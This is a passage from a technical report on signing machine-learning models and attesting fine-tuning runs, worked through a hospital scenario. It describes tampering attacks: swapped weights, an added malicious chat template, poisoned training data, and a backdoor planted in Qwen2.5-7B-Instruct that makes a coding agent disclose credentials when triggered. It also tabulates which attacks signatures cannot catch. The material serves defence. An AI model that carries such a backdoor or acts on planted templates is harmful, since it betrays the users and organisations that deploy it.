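This list is the manifest, and one signature covers all of it. If the publisher signed each file separately, an attacker could combine the new weights with the tokenizer from an older release, and every signature would still be valid. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry project Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends a single signed manifest partly for this reason. Staff from Google, NVIDIA and Thomson Reuters edited the paper.

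Hashing the hospital's 14 GB model takes 14 seconds on a computer that processes 1 GB per second. For very large models, CoSAI suggests hashing portions of each file separately so that several processors can share the work.

The tool then puts the manifest into a fixed form, so that the same files always produce the same bytes, and encodes it as an in-toto statement. In-toto is an open format for claims about software, in which each statement identifies the files by digest and attaches a claim to them. The statement goes into a simple wrapper called DSSE, and the tool signs the result:

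σ = Sign(k_private, m)

Here m is the wrapped statement, k_private is a key that only the publisher holds and σ is the signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check that σ is a valid signature for m, but they can't feasibly produce one for a different manifest without the private key.

A publisher can sign a model using its own key or a certificate from its organisation. A thief who copies a long-lived key can sign malicious models until someone notices. Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, avoids this with keys that last only a few minutes. The publisher logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that links this identity to a newly created key. The signing tool signs the model and discards the private key. Sigstore also records the signing in a public log, so others can confirm that it took place before the certificate expired.

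The signature is a separate file, so the publisher doesn't have to change the model or its format. The hospital's tool checks that the signature is valid and comes from the expected publisher. It then hashes the files on disk and compares the results with the manifest.

### Testing the signature on a tampered folder

Suppose an attacker with access to the hospital's storage replaces weights-2. The new file has the digest c6d2… instead of 40ab…, so verification fails. The attacker can write the new digest into the manifest, but then the signature no longer matches the manifest.

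A much smaller change would fail in the same way. For example, Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*.

An attacker can also sign the altered folder with their own key, which produces a valid signature from the wrong identity. OMS's command-line tool therefore has users specify the expected identity, and the identity provider that confirms it, when they verify a Sigstore signature. A team that copies these details from the download page gains little protection. The account behind the fake Privacy Filter could have signed its malware, and the signature would have passed a check that looked only at validity.

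The attacker could instead leave the four signed files unchanged and add a fifth containing a malicious chat template. The Transformers library can load a template from a separate file, so the new one could take effect even though the signed files are intact. A strict check requires the folder to contain exactly the files in the manifest, so the extra file makes it fail, but a check that only looks up the files named in the manifest will pass.

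The looser check is useful when a repository contains the same weights in several formats. Users can then verify only the files they need, which CoSAI counts as an advantage of separate digests. The hospital can avoid the risk by copying the verified files into an empty folder and loading the model from there.

In the last case, the publisher's training data is poisoned, or an employee plants a backdoor before the release. The publisher signs the resulting model, and verification succeeds. Help Net Security reports that the company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented processor to hide a backdoor in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When the model ran in a coding agent and the trigger appeared, it disclosed the project's credentials. Checking that copy against Alibaba's signature would show that it had been altered. If ProjectDiscovery had signed and published it as its own fine-tuned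 model, the signature would have been valid.

| What the attacker or publisher did | Signature on the manifest | Files named in the manifest | Result of verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced a weights file | Valid | One differs | Fails |
| Replaced it and edited the manifest | Invalid | All match | Fails |
| Replaced it and signed with another key | Valid for another identity | All match | Fails if the hospital requires the publisher's identity |
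| Added a chat template | Valid | All match | Fails only under a strict check |
| Poisoned the model before signing | Valid | All match | Succeeds |

### When the publisher signs and where the key comes from

A signature protects the files from signing to verification. CoSAI therefore recommends that publishers sign as soon as training ends, because an insider could otherwise alter the model before its release. A further signature at publication shows that the publisher meant to release this version. CoSAI recommends that users verify the model right after downloading it and, ideally, again just before loading it into memory.

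A signature can remain valid after the publisher withdraws the model it covers. An attacker who controls the download could deliver an earlier release with a known flaw, and it would pass verification. The hospital needs to record which version it approved as well as who signed it.

Converting a signed model in any way produces files that the original signature doesn't cover. If a volunteer quantizes the model, every weights file gets a new digest, and only the volunteer can vouch for the result. Merging an adapter into the base weights also changes the digests, so only the hospital can vouch for its own merged model. If the hospital keeps the adapter separate, it can still verify the base with the publisher's signature but has to sign the adapter itself.

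How well signing protects against a malicious hub altering a model depends on how users obtain the public key, so CoSAI's further claim that signing completely eliminates this risk is too strong. A hub that supplies the model, the signature and the key could replace all three. This is much harder if users get the key from the publisher's own website or compare it with a copy saved earlier.

### Integrity, provenance and property claims

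An OMS signature supports a narrow claim about a list of files, but publishers can also sign other claims. CoSAI distinguishes three kinds of claim, each of which names the party making it.

| Claim | General form | Example for the clinical model |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Identity A attests that model X has this digest | The hospital's IT department approved exactly these files |
| Provenance | Identity A attests that process P made model X from inputs I | The cloud company ran this script on this base and this dataset |
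| Property | Identity A attests that model X has property P | A testing company measured 94% accuracy on a named set of notes |

Anyone can check whether the files match the digest in an integrity claim. A provenance or property claim is harder to check, and the signature shows only who made it. CoSAI's approach lets users decide whom to trust. If a claim turns out to be false, the signed statement proves who made it, and users can stop trusting that party. This is a stronger deterrent for a company with a reputation to protect than for an attacker with a new account.

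A claim about a model's properties can also be true and still mislead. Souly and colleagues' backdoored model scored high on a science test. A signature on that score would prove who measured it, but the model would still contain the backdoor.

CoSAI also describes three maturity levels for organisations that sign models. At level 1, basic artifact integrity, the organisation treats a model as a sealed package and links its content to an identity. The hospital reaches this level when it verifies the publisher's signature on the base model and signs its own finished model.

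Level 2 is signature chaining and lineage. The hospital's signed statement would also identify the base model and the dataset by digest, and the supplier of each would sign it. One unsigned model breaks the chain, and some chains on Hugging Face are long. CoSAI recommends that verification tools keep any available partial proof instead of failing altogether.

Level 3 adds structured attestations, model provenance and automatic policy. For instance, the hospital's server could refuse any model that lacks a signed record of its training run or comes in pickle format.

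OMS mainly serves level 1. Its in-toto statements could carry other claims, but in June 2025 Maruseac and colleagues listed custom fields as a future feature, and in September CoSAI wrote that the project aimed to support signed provenance in future releases. The hospital should read an OMS signature only as an integrity claim unless it has confirmed that its version of the tool can record and check provenance. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) says that OpenSSF also planned to sign datasets.

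### Signing at NVIDIA and Kaggle

NVIDIA is the clearest case of adoption. Since March 2025, it has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalog, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. The catalog displays a "Signed" badge, and users can download the signature and check it with OpenSSF's tool. NVIDIA says it also signs the models in its NIM microservices, which are ready-made packages for running models.

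NVIDIA signs models just before publication, so the signature doesn't cover anything that happened between training and signing. The signature identifies NVIDIA as the publisher, even when another company trained the model. For example, NVIDIA illustrates its badge with the entry for Meta's Llama 3.1. A valid signature on that entry shows that NVIDIA released those files, but confirming that they are the files Meta released requires comparing them with Meta's own digests.

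NVIDIA tells users to fetch its public certificate from the NGC service itself. Someone who had taken over NGC could therefore try to supply a false certificate along with a false model, although users who had already saved the genuine certificate would notice. NVIDIA also advises users to check the digest of the signing tool when they install it, since an attacker could publish a fake version.

Google's Kaggle took a different approach, in which the hub signs models for its users. After a user uploads a model as usual, Kaggle obtains a short-lived Sigstore certificate for that user's account, signs the model and displays its status. To do this, a hub must become an identity provider, a service that can confirm to Sigstore who is logged in. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes signing as integrated into Kaggle but also calls the work an experiment and a prototype, so it is weak evidence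 that Kaggle signs all its models.

Automatic signing would remove nearly all the effort for publishers, but the signature would be only as secure as the hub account, because the hub would also sign uploads from anyone who broke into the account. A publisher that keeps its signing key elsewhere doesn't have this problem. The public log helps somewhat, because the real owner can search it for signatures they didn't make.

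### Hugging Face before and after the NVIDIA agreement

Hugging Face has long allowed a different kind of signature, in which contributors sign each commit with GPG, an encryption program. Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse*, copied 63,182 model repositories in August 2022 and found signed commits in 132 of them, or 0.21%. Of the 6,243 organisations they checked, 199 had proved that they controlled their web domain, and only two of those had a repository with signed commits.

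These figures are four years old, and the hub has grown about fiftyfold since. They also measure commit signing, not OMS adoption. A commit signature applies to a change in the repository's history, and ordinary download tools fetch the files without checking it. A publisher could sign every model with OMS and still count as unsigned in such a survey.

In *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), Schorlemmer and colleagues compared Hugging Face with two registries of program packages and one of container images. They tracked how signing changed after events such as new registry rules or news of an attack. Requiring signatures increased their number and dedicated tools improved their quality, but news of attacks had little effect. If models follow the same pattern, the malware cases of 2026 won't lead many publishers to sign unless hubs change their rules.

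On 3 September 2026, NVIDIA agreed to buy Hugging Face, the largest hub, for $12.93 billion, so it may soon be able to change the hub's rules. The companies expect to complete the deal in the first half of 2027 if competition authorities approve it, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *Nvidia kauft Hugging Face, jetzt unterschrieben*. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, promises better reliability, safety and model evaluation but doesn't mention signing. NVIDIA's experience with NGC still makes signing on Hugging Face more plausible.

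Huang says NVIDIA has contributed more than 500 models to Hugging Face, making it the largest contributor of open models and data. That is less than 0.02% of the hub's 3 million models. NVIDIA can sign its own releases as part of its normal publishing process, but a hub-wide rule would affect millions of uploads from people with no security staff.

### How much the documentation contains

The newest large measurement concerns documentation. An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a model's components, including its base model and datasets. In July 2026 Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, generated one for each of 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. Their tool, from the software security non-profit OWASP, collects whatever the publisher has put on the model's page.

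The tool scores each list out of 100. It calculates the share of fields present in each of five categories, multiplies it by the category's weight W and applies a penalty factor P for important gaps:

Score = P × Σ Wᵢ × (fields present / fields in total)ᵢ

The average score was 54.31. Multiplying the average shares by the weights shows where the points came from.

| Category | Maximum points | Average share of fields present | Average points |
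|---|---|---|---|
| Required format fields | 20 | 100% | 20.0 |
| General metadata | 20 | 40% | 8.0 |
| Name, version, licence and similar | 20 | 82% | 16.4 |
| Model card | 30 | 20% | 5.9 |
| Links to other sources | 10 | 68% | 6.8 |

The points add up to 57.0, so penalties removed about 5% on average. More than a third of the final score comes from required fields, such as the format version and serial number, which every generated list contains. A score of 54 therefore doesn't mean publishers document about half of what users need to know.

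Individual fields are more informative for a team that fine-tunes. Of the 97,940 lists, 39.35% named a dataset and 25.40% included hyperparameters. While 99.99% had a description, Erfan and colleagues found a meaningful one for only 211 models, or 0.22%. The other descriptions were placeholder text.

The fields for training information, intended use and ethical considerations were empty in every list. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the way the tool extracts information may affect which fields appear. The empty fields across almost 98,000 models are probably due more to the tool than to the publishers, since many model cards do describe intended use. The figures for datasets and hyperparameters are more credible because the tool was clearly able to find that information.

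Even a complete list of this kind would prove little, because the tool copies the publisher's statements without checking them. An attacker who can edit the model page can therefore change what the next list contains.

### Official advice and legal duties

Most guidance on signed models is voluntary. On 16 October 2026, *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) announced a joint paper by Microsoft and NVIDIA. The joint paper advises companies to verify an open model's origin with cryptographic signatures before they test its behaviour. Help Net Security quotes the paper's reason: "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves."

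Under this advice, a company could still use an unsigned model, but it should record the model's integrity as an open risk and decide how to limit that risk. The paper also recommends monitoring the model's repository for changes and maintaining safeguards that staff can update quickly, such as input and output filters.

The two companies have since also released tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reports that NVIDIA launched Model Risk Bench on 1 December, with shared risk definitions, tests and methods for further training. These help a company examine and improve a model's behaviour after it has checked the model's origin.

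*AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency (NSA), the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners in other countries, gives similar advice about data. It recommends tracking where training data comes from, checking its integrity with cryptographic hashes, and digitally signing trusted revisions of a dataset. For the hospital, this would mean a signature from the clinician or data manager who approved the final version, and a new signature after every correction.

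In *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advises developers to provide hashes or signatures for a model and its components. It advises anyone who acquires a model to verify the integrity and origin of the model, fine-tuning datasets, adapters and configuration settings before using them. This advice covers more of the inputs to fine-tuning than a signature on the base model does.

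Once the EU AI Act's binding rules for high-risk systems apply, they will require appropriate measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and the manipulation of pre-trained components. Providers will also have to document where their training data came from and how they used third-party models. A hospital that builds a system for its own use can count as the provider. Whether a note summariser is high-risk depends on its purpose, particularly whether it is a medical device that needs an independent assessment.

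| Document | Status | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and NVIDIA paper, 2026 | Company advice | Check signatures before testing; record unsigned models as an open risk |
| *AI Data Security*, 2025 | Government advice | Track data sources; use hashes and signed revisions |
| NIST practices, 2024 | Government advice | Publish hashes or signatures; verify acquired models, data and settings |
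| EU AI Act | Law, for systems within its scope | Appropriate measures against poisoning; documentation of data and third-party models |

The Act doesn't prescribe OMS or any other signature format, so a provider can choose its own measures. Signed inputs and saved digests would help a hospital show that it took the duty seriously, but they wouldn't be enough alone. Voluntary advice can become binding in practice if a customer writes it into a contract.

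### Why few publishers sign

CoSAI names compatibility as a main obstacle. Training libraries, hubs and deployment systems differ in how well they support signatures, and companies may need extra software to translate between formats. Organisations at different maturity levels also have to work together. When a company demands a full training record, its supplier can often provide only a basic signature, or none.

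Engineers may also not be asking for signatures. When Jiang and colleagues interviewed 12 people who reuse models from Hugging Face, ten complained about missing information and nine about performance that fell short of the publisher's claims. Only three mentioned security and privacy risks. The interviews predate the recent malware campaigns, and 12 people are too few to represent millions of users, but the answers may help explain why publishers put other things first.

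The work of signing also falls on the publisher, who has to manage an identity or key and sign every new version, while users get most of the protection. Users are protected only if they verify the signature, which is an extra step unless the software that loads the model does it automatically. A publisher that sees no one checking has little reason to keep signing. OpenSSF and Kaggle are trying to solve this by having the hub both sign models and verify the signatures.

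Signing could still protect many users even if most of the hub's 3 million repositories stayed unsigned. If the publishers of the 200 most popular models signed them and the common loading libraries checked the signatures by default, about half of downloads would be protected against tampering after release. Users of quantized and "uncensored" versions from volunteers would benefit least, because the original publisher did not produce those files.

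## What an attestation of a fine-tuning step would have to record

The hospital's IT department can sign the finished clinical model, but the signature proves only which files it approved. If researchers find poisoned rows in the public question set a year later, the hospital would need a signed record of the fine-tuning run to determine which version of the set went into its model, whether the script gave those rows extra weight, and which other models descend from this one.

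Software developers already have a format for such records. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an OpenSSF specification for documenting a build, the process that turns source code into a finished program. Google (2023) argued that a training run can count as a build, since it also turns inputs into an output. The comparison works for most of the record, but less well for inputs that an ordinary build doesn't have, such as the order of the training examples.

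### The base checkpoint

The first entry gives the repository name and commit of the base checkpoint, the digest of its manifest, and the publisher's signature or a note that there was none. The job has to compute the digest from the files it loads, immediately before training. If an engineer copies the digest from the download page, the record will look correct even after someone has swapped the weights in storage.

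The manifest has to include the tokenizer, configuration, chat template and any model code as well as the weights. CoSAI suggests reducing it to one root digest that other documents can use to refer to the whole model. If the team formats its examples with its own template, the record must also include that template's digest.

Recording a separate digest for each layer helps when fine-tuning should change only part of the model. If a team freezes some layers, matching digests from before and after show that those layers stayed the same. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) describes a program that computes these digests on the graphics processor as the model loads. It reports that hashing GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, takes up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor. In most settings, the paper's fastest method was between 11 and 269 times as fast as an ordinary processor, depending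 on the model and hash function. Either method adds little time to a job that runs for hours, but the speed matters to a service that loads models all day.

### The training data

Suppose the team has 4,000 notes with summaries and the 10,000 public rows. Its script removes 400 duplicates from the public set and holds back 400 notes for testing, which leaves 13,200 training examples. The record needs:

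- the digest of each source as it arrived
- the digest of the cleaning script and its settings
- the number of rows before and after cleaning
- the digest of each resulting split

If the attestation recorded only the digest of the final training file, nobody could connect that file to a particular version of the public set. The splits would also have to be recorded so that someone could check whether test notes had slipped into the training data, which would inflate the score. *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (2026) also lists the proportion of each class in every split. The hospital's equivalent would be the number of rows about each drug, which matters because an attacker needs very few false rows to dominate a rare subject.

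The record should also state where the rows came from. If a language model generated them, the record should identify that model, since hidden traits pass mainly between models that share a base. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) proposes covering each source's licence and preprocessing with the same cryptographic commitment as the data.

Data cleaning is a separate step and can have its own attestation. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), a study of attacks on a system that learns from sound recordings, proposes a pipeline in which each stage signs its output before the next stage uses it. Stokes, England and Kane (2021) had already recommended authenticating training data instead of searching it for poison, in *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*.

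Finally, the record has to specify the order of the examples. A random seed isn't quite enough, because another version of the library may shuffle differently from the same seed. Saving the order itself takes about 158 KB for three passes over 13,200 examples, at four bytes per row number. The same file shows how often each row occurred, so it would also reveal a raised sampling weight.

### Merkle trees for datasets

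A digest of the whole training file reveals any change, but to check a single row against it, a verifier needs the entire file. A Merkle tree removes this need. It hashes each record separately and then combines the digests in pairs until only one is left, the root. In the definition that *PrivaDE* (2025) uses, the digest of record mᵢ and the digest of each pair are

ℓᵢ = H(leaf ‖ i ‖ mᵢ)

v = H(node ‖ v_left ‖ v_right)

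H is the hash function, and ‖ joins values end to end. The fixed labels "leaf" and "node" prevent anyone from passing off an intermediate digest as a record. Including the position i ensures that swapping two different records changes the root.

For a dataset of four records, the tree combines ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ into v₁₂, ℓ₃ and ℓ₄ into v₃₄, and these two into the root. To prove that the third record belongs to the dataset, the hospital gives the verifier that record along with ℓ₄ and v₁₂, but not the other three records. The verifier computes ℓ₃ from the record, combines it with ℓ₄ to get v₃₄, combines v₁₂ with v₃₄, and compares the result with the root in the signed attestation.

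Each level of the tree adds one digest to the proof and doubles the number of records the tree can cover. A proof for a dataset of n records therefore needs log₂ n digests, rounded up (*Utility-Aware Data Pricing*, 2026). Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, proving that one record is among a million takes 20 digests. At 32 bytes each, they take up 640 bytes, while a plain list of a million digests takes up 32 MB. For the hospital's 13,200 examples, a proof needs 14 digests, or 448 bytes.

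Such a proof shows that a record was in the dataset, but does not show that the training job used it. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* likewise describes its Merkle trees and chained log as evidence that the records are intact, not that the computation was correct.

Proving that a record is absent is harder. A patient who withdrew consent might ask the hospital to show that their note wasn't in the data. The hospital could build a second tree with the digests in sorted order and reveal the two adjacent digests that the missing one would fall between. For a million records this takes at most two proofs, or 1,280 bytes, but the verifier has to trust that the tree is sorted. The proof also covers only the note's exact text, because changing a single comma changes the digest. *Training Witnesses* (2026) aims to prove the stronger claim that the training run didn't use certain data.

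Shuffling causes a practical problem. The job reads rows in random order, and one batch can mix rows from several suppliers, each with its own signature. Gan and Ghodsi solve this with a hash that adds up the digests of the rows:

D = Σ h(mᵢ) mod q

The program keeps a running total for each supplier and compares it with the signed value after a full pass over the data. By then the model has trained on every row, including any that someone altered, so a mismatch means discarding the run. The total is also the same whatever order the rows are in, so it doesn't reveal whether they were reordered, which is another reason to record that order separately.

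### Settings, code and hardware

*OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking training done by an outside provider, gives a useful minimum list of settings to record. Before training starts, the parties fix the optimiser, loss function, batch size, stopping rule and preprocessing, along with enough information to reconstruct every batch. For a LoRA job, the hospital would add the adapter's rank, scaling constant α and initialization, and the matrices it modifies. It would also add any privacy settings, including the noise level.

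The record needs the complete configuration as the program resolved it, including defaults, which are easy to miss. An engineer may set a dozen values and let the training library fill in many more, such as the learning-rate schedule or the limit on gradient size. A new version of the library can then change a default while the engineer's configuration file stays the same.

The record has to identify the commit of the training script and the digest of the software image, the package of libraries and system files in which the job runs, because the code can override even a complete configuration. For example, a script could read a learning rate of 0.00002 and then multiply it by five. Identifying the code and image also covers the loss function, which is part of the code, and extensions like the one Rahaman and colleagues used to amplify a poisoned image.

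The remaining entries are the random seeds of all the libraries and the type, number and driver version of the processors. Different hardware can round numbers slightly differently, so anyone repeating the run needs this information.

A verifier can't tell from a recorded seed whether someone tried a thousand seeds and kept the most harmful result. The team could prevent this by committing to all the other inputs before taking the seed from a public source of random numbers. A platform that logs every run, including discarded ones, would at least make repeated attempts visible.

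### Intermediate checkpoints, output and evaluation

With 16 examples per batch, the hospital's three passes take 2,475 steps. Recording a digest of the job's state every 100 steps adds 24 digests, less than 1 KB, to the record. A verifier can then repeat one stretch of the run instead of the whole job, if the hospital also keeps the saved states.

Storage depends on the training method. A state contains the trainable weights and the optimiser's two running averages, which together take 12 bytes per trainable parameter at full precision. For the 16.8-million-parameter LoRA adapter from the start of the report, that is about 0.2 GB per state and 5 GB for the run. For full fine-tuning of 7 billion parameters, it is 84 GB per state and 2 TB for the run. *Training Witnesses* goes further by committing to the weights, optimiser state and data at every step, so it needs an especially fast way to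 compute digests.

The output entry lists a digest of each file the job releases. Evaluation results need to include the digest of the file tested, to show which file the score belongs to. The hospital's team tests the model, then quantizes it and deploys the quantized version, so a record would show one digest for the file that scored 94% and another for the file used to summarise patients' notes. Running the test again on the quantized file would give the team a score for the version it deploys.

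A useful evaluation entry also records the test set's digest, the number of examples, the scoring code and who ran the test.

### Who signs the record

If the training script writes and signs its own record, a malicious script can invent the contents. SLSA therefore has the platform write the record from outside the job. It calls this platform the builder, which includes the hardware and the people who operate it. The cloud company would be the builder for the hospital's run, and the attestation is only as reliable as that company.

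Under SLSA's rules, verifiers also have to decide which identity may sign for which builder, and accept only those pairs. They would reject one cloud company's signature on a record from another company's platform, even if the signature was cryptographically valid.

Other people have to vouch for what the platform can't observe. The cloud company knows that a dataset with a certain root was given to the job as input, but only the hospital's data manager can confirm that clinicians reviewed it. The complete record is therefore a set of signed statements that refer to each other by digest.

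### Where the fields fit in SLSA

An SLSA record separates external parameters, which the customer sets and verifiers must check, from internal parameters, which the trusted platform sets. It lists the files used in the build as resolved dependencies and additional files the run produces as byproducts.

| Field for the clinical model | Place in SLSA | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Output files | Subject | Nothing |
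| Base checkpoint, datasets, code, software image | Resolved dependencies | Standard labels for "base model" and "training data" |
| Settings and seeds that the team chose | External parameters | Nothing |
| Full configuration with defaults | Byproducts, as a digest | A requirement to include it |
| Order of the examples | No standard place | The team can list an order file as a dependency |
| Filters and splits | Separate record of the cleaning job | Standard names |
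| Hardware and drivers | Internal parameters, or implied by the builder | A requirement to include or check them |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Byproducts | SLSA advises against listing every intermediate file |
| Evaluation results | No place in the build record | A separate attestation |
| Platform that ran the job | Builder | Nothing |
| Identity that signs | Signature around the record | Nothing |

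Some of these gaps could lead to mistakes. The list of dependencies has no order, so a verifier could see two model digests without knowing which one the job fine-tuned and which one only generated data. SLSA also requires only a best effort to make the list complete, even at its third build level. Platforms that follow SLSA record only the parameter values that someone passed in, so the defaults don't appear among the parameters.

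SLSA allows custom fields, but a verifier ignores any it doesn't recognise, so they can't hold anything essential. A better solution is a build type for fine-tuning, a public document that defines the name and meaning of each parameter and dependency. The in-toto project, whose statement format SLSA uses, also accepts proposals for new types of claim. Evaluation results could go in a separate in-toto statement or in the current SLSA specification's section on verified properties, which is for claims that don't fit elsewhere.

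SLSA's third build level requires the external parameters to be complete, meaning that an outsider has no other way to influence the run. Many research teams would fail this test because their engineers can log in to the machine during training and change files or restart from another checkpoint. The hospital would have to submit the job with its configuration file and then not intervene while it runs. SLSA recommends keeping such a file in version control, so that one digest covers all the settings in it.

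SLSA version 1.2, announced in November 2025 (SLSA, 2025), doesn't settle these questions. The project is still developing tracks for the build environment and for dependencies, and these could cover some of the missing fields.

### Chains of adapters, merges and quantized versions

The hospital's deployed model comes from at least four steps, each of which produces new files and needs its own record.

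| Step | Inputs | Output | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | The publisher's own data and code | Base model | Publisher |
| LoRA fine-tuning | Base model, dataset, recipe | Adapter | Cloud company |
| Merge | Base model, adapter, scaling constant | Merged model | Hospital |
| Quantization | Merged model, method, any sample texts | Deployed model | Hospital |

The last row includes sample texts because some quantization methods use them to decide how to round the weights. Those texts are one more dataset that someone could tamper with.

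To chain the steps, each record includes the digests of its inputs' records. If Sₖ is the signed statement for step k, its digest is

aₖ = H(Sₖ)

and the next statement contains aₖ along with the digest of the model itself. Changing an old statement changes its digest, so it no longer matches the later ones. Someone who starts with the deployed model can follow the chain back to the publisher. When a team merges several models, the chain branches, and every parent needs a history of its own.

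The effect of a missing record depends on the step. If the merge record is missing, the hospital can repeat the merge with the same software and number format and compare the digests, because the merge is a fixed calculation. A missing fine-tuning record is worse, because no signed statement connects the adapter to a dataset or a recipe, and repeating the training may not produce exactly the same bytes.

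The first link is often the weakest, since a publisher may sign a release without documenting how the model was trained. The hospital's chain then begins with the base model's digest, and the hospital has to take everything before that on trust. A verification tool should report how far back it could check. If it accepts a model without reporting a gap in its history, an attacker can hide a step by deleting its record.

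A long chain of signed records is unlikely to be complete unless nearly everyone participates. Chen and colleagues found that, in a sample of popular models, developers had declared the base of 68.5% of the derived ones. If each step had the same chance of having a signed record, independently of the other steps, only about 10% of six-step chains would be complete (0.685⁶ ≈ 0.10).

### Which attacks the record would expose

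A verifier can use a recorded field to detect an attack only if they have something to compare it with. For example, a reviewer who sees a learning rate of 0.0001 can't tell whether someone changed it unless they know which rate the team approved.

| Attack | Field that would expose it | Comparison needed |
|---|---|---|
| Lookalike or hijacked repository | Base digest and publisher's signature | Expected publisher and approved version |
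| Base weights swapped in storage | Base digest, computed at loading | Publisher's manifest |
| Altered tokenizer, template or model code | Manifest of the whole folder | Publisher's manifest |
| Dataset changed after review | Dataset root | Root that the reviewer signed |
| Data from a model with a hidden trait | Origin of the data | Base of the generating model; this shows a risk, not an attack |
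| Raised learning rate, epochs or sampling weight | Full configuration and order file | Approved configuration |
| Harmful order of clean examples | Order file | Order that the approved code and seed produce |
| Altered script or malicious extension | Code commit and software image | Reviewed versions |
| Filter or privacy step switched off | Code, configuration and row counts | Approved configuration |
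| Finished model swapped before deployment | Output digest | Files on the server |
| Poisoned rows present before the review | None | |
| Backdoor in the publisher's own release | None | |
| Hidden behaviour that fine-tuning activates | None | |
| Malicious code that a reviewer approved | None | |
| Seed chosen after many trial runs | None | |
| Memory fault during training | None | |
| False record from a dishonest platform | None | |

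The record can be entirely accurate in every row marked "None" except the last, where a false record can look just like a true one. Evaluation results might reveal some of these attacks by chance, for example if fine-tuning had made the model insert advertising. Intermediate checkpoints could help find a memory fault, but only if someone repeated that part of the run.

Once researchers have discovered an attack some other way, the hospital can use the record to identify which models to withdraw. If the engineer says a tripled learning rate was a typing error, the record couldn't prove intent, but together with the configuration file's history it would show who changed the value and when.

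### Atlas

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a prototype that collects much of this record automatically. A small program runs beside the training job, hashes every file that enters or leaves it, and tracks changes to the weights, hyperparameters and configuration. The program writes the results in the format of C2PA, a standard first used to document the origin of photographs and news images. According to C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, the same kind of record can hold a dataset's hash, so that users can detect later changes to the dataset.

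The job runs in Intel TDX, a trusted execution environment that isolates it in hardware and can report a signed measurement of its software. When the job ends, the program signs the record with a key from this environment and sends it to a log where operators can only add entries. Each record contains the hashes of the records for its inputs, so the steps form a chain.

Before another job uses the model, a verification service checks it in three stages. The service compares signatures and digests with known good values, checks that the recorded process ran as expected, and follows the chain back as far as the user's policy requires.

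Spoczynski and colleagues tested Atlas on two fine-tuning jobs. One adapted BERT, and the other adapted BGE reranker models, which sort search results by relevance, on Intel Xeon processors. Atlas slowed training by less than 8% in all tests, mainly because it had to write records. Verification time grew in proportion to model size, and reusing earlier results cut it by up to half.

The paper presents these results as preliminary, with more thorough measurements planned. It doesn't give the length of the runs, the size of the datasets or the variation between repeated runs, so the figure may not hold for a model with 7 billion parameters. Its security analysis argues that the design would detect tampering but doesn't report any attempted attacks.

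The prototype's hardware protection is also incomplete. It covers the ordinary processor and the transfer of data to a graphics processor, but Spoczynski and colleagues describe support for attesting graphics processors as a remaining challenge. The hospital's weights would change on the graphics processor. The project's software has since become compatible with more than one format, including SLSA's, which *atlas-cli 0.2.0* can write.

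### A gate that checks records before use

Records achieve little unless they are checked. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose an automatic gate that examines a model or dataset before it enters training or deployment. (They are a different team from the Tan and colleagues who planted a backdoor with the answer "Sure".) The gate verifies any signatures and attestations, rejects unsafe file formats and scans for malicious code. It then admits, blocks or quarantines the artifact and saves the reasons.

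The proposal divides the evidence into two groups of six claims:

| Training claims | Release claims |
|---|---|
| Datasets and how the job samples them | Name, version and digest |
| Scripts, configuration and commits | Safe file formats |
| Libraries and software image | Any custom code in the package |
| Hyperparameters and seeds | Results of malware scans |
| Processors and drivers | Results of basic tests |
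| Times, log checksum and output digests | Permissions needed at deployment |

The training claims cover most of the hospital's list but don't explicitly include the base checkpoint, which is the most important input to a fine-tuned model. Some values appear only as hashes. A verifier can use a hash to confirm a setting it already expects, but not to enforce a maximum learning rate.

Tan and colleagues consider a model from a public hub that lacks a signing identity and uses a format that can run code on loading. The gate quarantines it and lists what is missing. If the organisation has a sandbox, it can load the model there and block it if it tries to contact an unknown server. This would have worked well against much of the malware found on Hugging Face in 2026. A safetensors model with poisoned weights and a valid record would probably pass, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that subtle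 backdoors need other checks.

This position paper reports no measured overhead. It proposes measuring the delay for each artifact, the number of false alarms on clean artifacts, and how often staff have to make exceptions. It also proposes measuring the share of attack steps that trigger at least one rule, but a gate that quarantined everything would get a perfect score on that measure, so the number of false alarms matters just as much. Few models on public hubs are signed, so a strict gate would quarantine most of them, and busy engineers would soon ask for a way around it.

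### Comparison with bills of materials

An AI bill of materials lists what a model contains, while an attestation of a training run describes how a particular job produced it. The two main formats for bills of materials, CycloneDX and SPDX, both have fields for models and datasets. The two kinds of document overlap somewhat, because SPDX also has a part for describing builds.

| | Typical AI bill of materials | Attestation of the run |
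|---|---|---|
| Licence, intended use, known limits | Yes | Usually not |
| Base model and datasets | By name, sometimes with a digest | By digest of the files that the job loaded |
| Hyperparameters | If the publisher enters them | Full configuration |
| Data order, seeds and software image | Rarely | Yes |
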